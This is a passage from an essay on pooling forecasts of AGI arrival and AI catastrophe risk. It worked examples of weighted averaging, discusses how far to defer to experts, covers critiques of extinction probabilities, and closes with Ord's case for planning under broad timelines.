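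Neither method can give an answer outside the range of the forecasts, even when the right answer lies there. Suppose two experts start at 10% and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 25%. Each has tripled the odds, so together the evidence multiplies them by nine, and the right answer is 50%. To allow for this, some forecasters push the pooled figure further from 50% or from a starting estimate. The effective number of sources for forecasts of AI progress is near 1.5, so the forecasters have little separate evidence to combine, and the adjustment should be small or zero.

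### Epoch's 2023 forecasts

Epoch AI gave these probabilities of transformative AI or AGI by 2030 in its January 2023 review. The weights come from its staff's ratings of how much they trusted each source.

| Forecast | Probability | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 0.136 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 0.408 | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 0.389 | 0.40 |
| Cotra | 15% | 0.176 | 0.17 |
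| Karnofsky | 24% | 0.316 | 0.12 |

Raising each of the odds to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives combined odds of 0.308, which is a probability of 0.308/1.308, or about 24%. Epoch AI reported 25%, probably because it pooled curves fitted to each forecast rather than the rounded figures.

Other choices make little difference:

| Weights | Geometric mean of odds | Average of probabilities |
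|---|---|---|
| Epoch's | 24% | 24% |
| Equal | 21% | 22% |
| Epoch's, without the survey and Metaculus | 24% | 24% |
| Equal, with Cotra and Karnofsky as one source | 21% | 22% |
| The staff member who most trusted Cotra | 20% | 21% |
| Either of the two staff members who gave Samotsvety and Metaculus 81% between them | 26% | 27% |

With each of the eight staff members' weights, the geometric method gives answers from 20 to 26%. The answers are close because all five forecasts lie between 12 and 29%, and no set of weights can produce an answer outside that range. Dropping both the survey and Metaculus removes the highest forecast and one of the lowest, so their effects on the answer cancel.

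Epoch AI acknowledged that the forecasts were not fully comparable. Samotsvety was forecasting a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, while Cotra was forecasting AI that transforms the economy. The forecasts were also made at different times. They were so close together, though, that correcting for these differences would probably still have given a result between a fifth and a quarter.

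### When the weights decide the answer

The two catastrophe forecasts from 2022 are a different matter. This table pools 25% with 2.25%, the middle of the range that Metaculus implied.

| Weight on the 25% forecast | Geometric mean of odds | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 20% |
| 50% | 8% | 14% |
| 20% | 4% | 7% |

The combined forecast ranges from 4 to 20%, depending on whom the reader trusts and which method they use. Making sure the forecasts answer the same question matters about as much. For example, replacing 25% with the converted figure of 12% lowers the equal-weight geometric average from 8 to 5%.

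In a case like this, a single number hides how much the answer depends on the weight given to each forecast. It is better to calculate the answer at each plausible weight and see whether the decision changes. A government that would fund safety research at any risk above 1% would do so at every plausible weight, so it doesn't need to choose between the forecasts. If its threshold is 10%, the decision depends on which forecasts it trusts more.

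### AGI by the end of 2030, on the forecasts of 2026

The same calculation is harder with newer forecasts, because few give a probability for 2030. LEAP defines AGI most clearly, as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work, so the question here is whether such AI will exist by the end of 2030.

The LEAP experts' answers from April and May imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and at most 80% by 2100. A constant chance of 2.1% a year fits both figures and gives about 9% by the end of 2030, but the panel may not have expected the rate to be constant.

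In July, the median forecast on Metaculus was November 2030, which implies a probability of about 50% by the end of that year. Metaculus's definition includes a robot task that LEAP's leaves out, but its written tests are easier than doing professional work. These differences have opposite effects on the probability, so the figure can stay at 50%.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors wrote in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They were not forecasting when AI could do all professional work, so a reader has to add assumptions to get a forecast for AGI. For example, if such an advance gives an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance of AGI by then is 60%.

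Several well-known forecasts have to be left out of the combined forecast. Hassabis gave a range of dates without probabilities, and Legg's 65% is for a lower standard. Samotsvety's last forecast predates GPT-4. The latest AI Impacts survey is two years old, and its dates for human-level AI differ by 56 years depending on which of two wordings the question used.

| Specialists (60%) | Metaculus (50%) | LEAP experts (9%) | Geometric mean of odds | Average of probabilities |
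|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 35% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 45% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 21% | 27% |

With the geometric method, moderate changes in the weights now shift the answer by 24 points, compared with six for the weights of Epoch's staff in 2023. The sources' forecasts now differ more, so a reader has to decide which sources to trust.

The specialists' 60% is the least certain input because it depends on guesses. Replacing it with 45% or 75% changes the equal-weight answer from 35% to 30% or 40%. Overlap between the sources has a larger effect. Metaculus users read these same specialists, and treating Metaculus and the specialists as one source, with LEAP as the other, lowers the answer from 35% to 26%.

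The age of the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts, however, is a reason to raise the estimate, because both came before METR's November finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If that finding would have doubled the odds in both forecasts, the equal-weight estimate rises from 35 to 46%. Given both the overlap and the age of the forecasts, about one in three is a fair summary, and anything from 20 to 45% is defensible.

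### Errors and the direction they push

Double counting pulls the combined forecast towards whichever opinion appears most often. Lifland gave AI takeover a 35% chance and was also one of the 11 forecasters behind Samotsvety's 25%. Pooling 25% and 2.25% equally, using the geometric mean of odds, gives 8%. Adding Lifland as a third equal source raises that to 14%, although he adds almost no new information. Counting several sceptics from one superforecaster team as separate sources would make the answer too low.

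Treating correlated sources as independent also makes people too confident. If five sources have a correlation of 0.6, the margin of error should be about 1.8 times as wide as the one they calculate by assuming independence.

False precision makes the range too narrow but doesn't move the estimate up or down. The 2026 calculation rests on a guessed slowdown, a guessed growth path and three rough weights, so reporting the result as 34.6% would be too precise. More elaborate weights don't necessarily help. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that simple methods, which assume equal skill or unrelated errors, often hold up well when there is little history to learn from, possibly because estimating skill and correlation introduces new errors. The AI 2025 survey had only about ten scored questions, which is enough to give one group somewhat more weight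 than another but not to choose between weights of 0.31 and 0.34.

Choosing weights that favour what the reader already believes is the hardest of these errors to notice, because each choice can be defended separately. A worried reader can exclude Metaculus as shallow, keep Lifland and Samotsvety as separate sources and average the probabilities, which gives 30%. An unworried reader can keep Metaculus, give it 80% of the weight because of its broad user base and use the geometric method, which gives 4%.

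Writing down the weights and the method before looking up the forecasts mostly prevents readers from choosing sources for their answers. A reader who has already seen the forecasts can check for this by imagining that two sources had swapped numbers, so that Metaculus's forecast was 25% and Samotsvety's was 2.25%. If the reader would then want to swap the weights too, they were choosing sources for their answers.

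## How much weight to keep for your own judgment

Anyone who compares AI forecasts carefully will form their own opinion. If the combined forecast from a reader's sources is a one in four chance of AGI by the end of 2030, but the reader thinks it is more likely than not, the reader has to decide how far to move toward the combined forecast.

### The case for deferring almost entirely

Most readers have spent hours on questions that Cotra, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt have studied for years. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis compares an amateur's judgment to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have checked the clock, you learn almost nothing more from the sundial. Lewis thinks that even among equals, your own conviction should count no more than anyone else's.

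His example is Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence about one of them. Adam is 80% sure it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%. Adam's 80% already reflects what he saw when he examined the leaves, so he would be counting that evidence twice if he gave his own figure more weight than the outsider does because he had seen them himself.

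Elga argues for a similar conclusion using an example about horse races. Two friends consider themselves equally good at judging close finishes, and they disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she could conclude that she had been right about 70 times and her friend about 30. She would have shown herself to be the better judge without checking any results, which is absurd. Elga concludes that she should think each of them equally likely to be right.

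Experts have made many wrong forecasts about AI, and people who distrust experts often point to such failures. Lewis replies by asking, "How are you better?" Superforecasters' misses on MATH and the Olympiad count against them, but those misses don't justify preferring your own judgment if you would have done no better in 2022.

The best weights depend on how accurate people are relative to each other. If a question is so hard that it doubles everyone's error variance, including the reader's, the weights stay the same. The critic who argued with Larsen about superforecasters discussed the view that one's own guess is as good as any when nobody has proved to be an expert, and thought it was probably true at the margin but greatly overrated.

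### When opponents don't see each other as equals

Elga argues that people can give equal weight to the opinions of their equals without losing most of their convictions, even though some intelligent person disagrees with almost every one. His reason is that people seldom regard their opponents as equals on the question at hand. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she has a reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

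AI forecasters are often in Ann's position. Larsen discounts superforecasters partly because he thinks they compare AI with ordinary technologies when they should compare it with a new species. On Elga's view he may discount them for this reason, but a superforecaster who thinks the species comparison is silly may also discount him. A newcomer with no settled view on such questions has no basis for discounting either side, and would do better to compare their track records.

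Elga also considers two friends splitting a modest restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $28, and the other calculates $280. The first can reasonably trust her own answer, because people who get absurd answers have usually made a mistake. But if her friend finds $28 equally absurd, and each side has been right about half the time in past disputes of this kind, she no longer has that reason to favor her own answer. Many people on each side of the debate about human extinction from AI find the other side's estimate absurd, so in that debate, finding an estimate absurd is poor evidence that it is wrong.

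Most philosophers who study disagreement reject strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently give it up. Lewis admits this is awkward and makes an exception for views about modesty itself. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, defends a similar exception, under which people move toward others' views on many subjects but not on how to handle disagreement.

### What a group loses when everyone defers

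Larsen thinks people should defer less even if this makes them wrong more often. When people in a group constantly adopt each other's opinions, they produce fewer new ideas and pass errors along. They also end up with vaguer beliefs than the people they copied, because it is hard to convey all the reasoning behind a view. He would rather people reported their own views, since others learn more from those.

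The 2026 essay *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* describes how deference can go wrong for one person. The writer couldn't see how to improve on Kokotajlo's or Cotra's forecasts, or how to choose between them. The writer half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die and rolling it to decide whose forecast to plan a career around.

Rolling a die to choose a forecaster would be a bad method even for someone determined to defer. Suppose two forecasters give an event 20% and 80%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.04, so choosing one at random gives an expected score of 0.34. Averaging their forecasts gives 50% and a better score of 0.25. The comparison is the same if the event doesn't happen.

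The essay concludes that there is no neutral way to defer, because any choice of forecaster favours some quality, such as calibration in superforecasters or inside information in company leaders. Lewis accepts a version of this problem. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would probably have dismissed a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was coming. Anyone deferring to "the experts" first had to know enough to see that the question was about physics.

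Understanding the reasons for a forecast also lets people respond to news. Someone who copied Kokotajlo's January 2026 date without knowing his reasons would not have known how METR's November findings affected it, and would have had to wait for him to publish a new date.

Larsen's arguments are mostly about what is good for a group, so they are compatible with Lewis's claim that an individual will usually be more accurate by deferring. In one simulation of people making guesses, each person did best by copying the group average outright until the group was about 78% deferent, after which mixing in some independent judgment was better. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but the incentive to benefit from other people's independent guesses without contributing one is realistic.

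### How independent a private opinion is

Larsen's critic doubted that thinking for yourself protects you much against groupthink, because the people around you influence which objections you look for and which facts seem important. AI safety researchers who all "think for themselves" can still have learned the same arguments from the same few colleagues.

Clarke warned in a post that people can mistake trust in a speaker for agreement with a technical argument, and Emrik's comment on the post suggests a way to check. If a belief comes from understanding how something works, several different observations would change it. A reader who expects AGI by 2030 because "compute is scaling" should be able to say how that date would change if chip production stalled, or if the next model were much bigger but hardly better. If the reader would change the date only because Lifland changed his, they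 are deferring to Lifland.

People can also move away from a view because of who holds it. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, called this "anti-deference". His example was AI safety researchers who become more confident that AGI is near when they hear Gary Marcus doubt that current methods can produce it. Marcus's doubts should raise their confidence only if he is more likely to voice them when AGI is near, and there is no obvious reason to think he is.

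### Arguing from one number and acting on another

Lewis suggests keeping the two probabilities separate, sharing the independent impression and acting on the all-things-considered view. His example is the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories in public but thinks that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the policy most economists favour. Sumner's arguments might improve the consensus without the public bearing the risk that he is wrong.

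The separation is hard to maintain. One AI forecaster gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He said he usually states numbers close to his own view to avoid starting a cascade, and that allowing for other people's views would make his distribution somewhat wider and its median later. But he couldn't fully separate his own view from theirs, because he had formed it by talking to many people.

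An independent impression should still include doubts about one's own reasoning. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguished between a private view, which allows for base rates and the chance that one's model is wrong, and a belief that also takes other people's opinions into account. The private view is more useful to publish. Someone whose model gives 90%, but who knows that such models often fail, should report a lower figure even before considering what anyone else thinks.

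Researchers who act on their all-things-considered view can still work on ideas that experts doubt. Suppose a researcher's own estimate is that an unusual safety method has a 60% chance of working, but they lower this to 10% after considering colleagues' doubts. The method is still worth trying if success would be worth more than ten times the resources needed to try it.

### From 60% to 29%

Suppose Maya independently estimates a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and her sources' pooled forecast is 25%. AI forecasters overlap so much that a pool of them may be worth only about 1.5 independent forecasters. If Maya is as reliable as one independent forecaster, her estimate would get a weight of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%.

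Maya has spent only about 50 hours on the question, though, and each specialist has spent about 5,000. Cutting her vote to a hundredth would be too much, because people learn more in their first 50 hours than in their last 50. She instead halves her vote for every tenfold shortfall in hours, which leaves a quarter of a vote. Her Brier score on past AI questions was 0.20 and her sources' was 0.18, so she multiplies by 0.18/0.20, or 0.9. Her vote is then 0.225, and its weight is 0.225/(0.225 + 1.5), or 13%.

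Taking the geometric mean of odds with that weight gives

(0.6/0.4)^0.13 × (0.25/0.75)^0.87 ≈ 0.41,

which is a probability of 29%. The table applies the same method to other people who start at 60%, halving the vote again for anyone with no record.

| Hours spent | Record | Weight on own view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 4% | 26% |
| 50 | Slightly worse than the sources | 13% | 29% |
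| 500 | Equal to the sources | 25% | 33% |
| 5,000 | Equal to the sources | 40% | 38% |

The halving rule is a guess, but Maya's answer doesn't depend much on it. She would end at 33% if each tenfold shortfall reduced her vote by a quarter, and at 26% if it reduced her vote by three quarters, so she would have to give up most of her confidence whichever rule she used.

The time a forecaster has spent on a subject and their track record can also give conflicting evidence about how much to trust them. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* accepts that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk longer than anyone, but argues that his overconfident predictions at least cancel this out. When the two conflict, the track record is better evidence if it covers enough questions, because the reason to value time spent thinking is that it should make forecasts more accurate.

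Maya should also ask why she disagrees with her sources. If she got her 60% from Kokotajlo and the pool already includes him, she should give her own view almost no weight. If she knows something the sources didn't, Lewis recommends estimating what they would forecast if they knew it. Suppose they all made their forecasts before METR's November findings, and the findings would have doubled their odds. The pooled forecast then rises 15 points, from 25% to 40%, and adding her own view raises it only about three more, to 43%.

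### Acting without a reliable number

Some people reject forecasts of extinction risk from AI altogether. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: induction, deduction and subjective judgment. Insurers use induction when they estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers' accidents, but no past event is similar enough to an AI catastrophe. Astronomers partly use deduction, since they can calculate from physics how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves subjective judgments, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guesses, and these vary enormously. In the XPT, a quarter of AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters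 put it near zero.

They also argue that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of ordinary questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell from their Brier scores which was better. This exaggerates the difficulty, because roughly a thousand would be enough if both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%. But good results on rare floods or bank failures would not show that a forecaster can also judge the risk from AI, and the two essayists are right that nobody has solved that problem.

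They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to one-time events, a practice that Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends. They accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, and that companies and individuals may find extinction forecasts helpful. They worry about governments using extinction forecasts, because governments have to justify restrictions to people who disagree. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development.

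The best reply is that a government that refuses to use a number still acts as if it had one. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 1% of whatever it is now, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The measure is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe, p, satisfies

p × 0.01 × $100 trillion > $1 billion,

or if p is above 0.1%. If the government declines, it is either betting that the risk is lower than that or doubting that the measure would work so well.

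In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, finds such an assumption in the essay itself, which predicts that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman asks by how much. A reader of the essay added that if the risk is so uncertain, policies should also help if it turns out to be high.

Numbers also make inconsistent beliefs easier to spot, as one of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows. She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which they give a 1% chance. The attack scenario alone contributes a risk of 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total estimate.

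Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for a democracy, and it is a good reason not to ban a technology on the basis of a survey median of 5%. But it only covers who has to justify a policy, so a government that follows it still has to decide how much to spend on precautions that restrict nobody.

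### When the choice of source stops mattering

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that experts have disagreed about AI dates for so long that everyone should have "broad timelines", meaning a distribution that gives serious weight to both early and late arrival. His median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% chance that it would arrive between three and 100 years after he wrote. People known for early dates often have broad distributions too. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

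A broad distribution doesn't justify picking whichever date suits you. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Planning only for the most likely period is also a mistake. Ord calculated from Kokotajlo's distribution that AI had a 28% chance of reaching the level of top human experts during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance of doing so in the next, so a plan that worked only in the next term would fail about two times in three.

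Ord's own decision was whether to write another book, which would take about five years to have an effect. He gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving first, so the book kept 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. More generally, suppose a slow project would be worth V times as much as the best quick one, but nothing if AI arrives before it pays off. It is the better choice if the chance of AI arriving first is below

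1 − 1/V.

Kokotajlo's median at the time was about four years away, so he gave AI a little over a 50% chance of arriving within five years. For a project worth three times the alternative, the limit is 67%, so it is worth starting under either his forecast or Ord's. For a project worth 1.2 times the alternative, the limit is 17%, so it isn't worth starting under either forecast. The choice of forecast matters only if the project is worth between 1.25 and a little over two times the alternative. Both forecasts predate METR's November findings, and doubling their odds moves that range to between 1.5 and a little over three.

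The calculation assumes that quick work is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Ord notes that safety research may do more good now, while few people are doing it, which favours quick projects. One commenter went further and advised most people to concentrate on early arrival, because the danger would be greater and today's plans would be more likely to fit. MacAskill and Taylor (2026) dispute that early scenarios deserve this priority in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*.

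The same test works for forecasts of danger. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance that a technology humanity might not survive will be developed within a decade justifies urgent research and precautions. A reader who agrees can support safety research without deciding whose forecast is best, but may need to decide before supporting a halt to AI development, which would mean giving up far more.

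*Enough about AI timelines* recommends that people whose plans change with every new forecast look for a plan that depends less on timelines. That is good advice for choosing a career or a research topic, but some plans have to take timelines into account. A group lobbying for AI laws, for example, needs to know whether the current US administration or a later one is likely to make the most important decisions.
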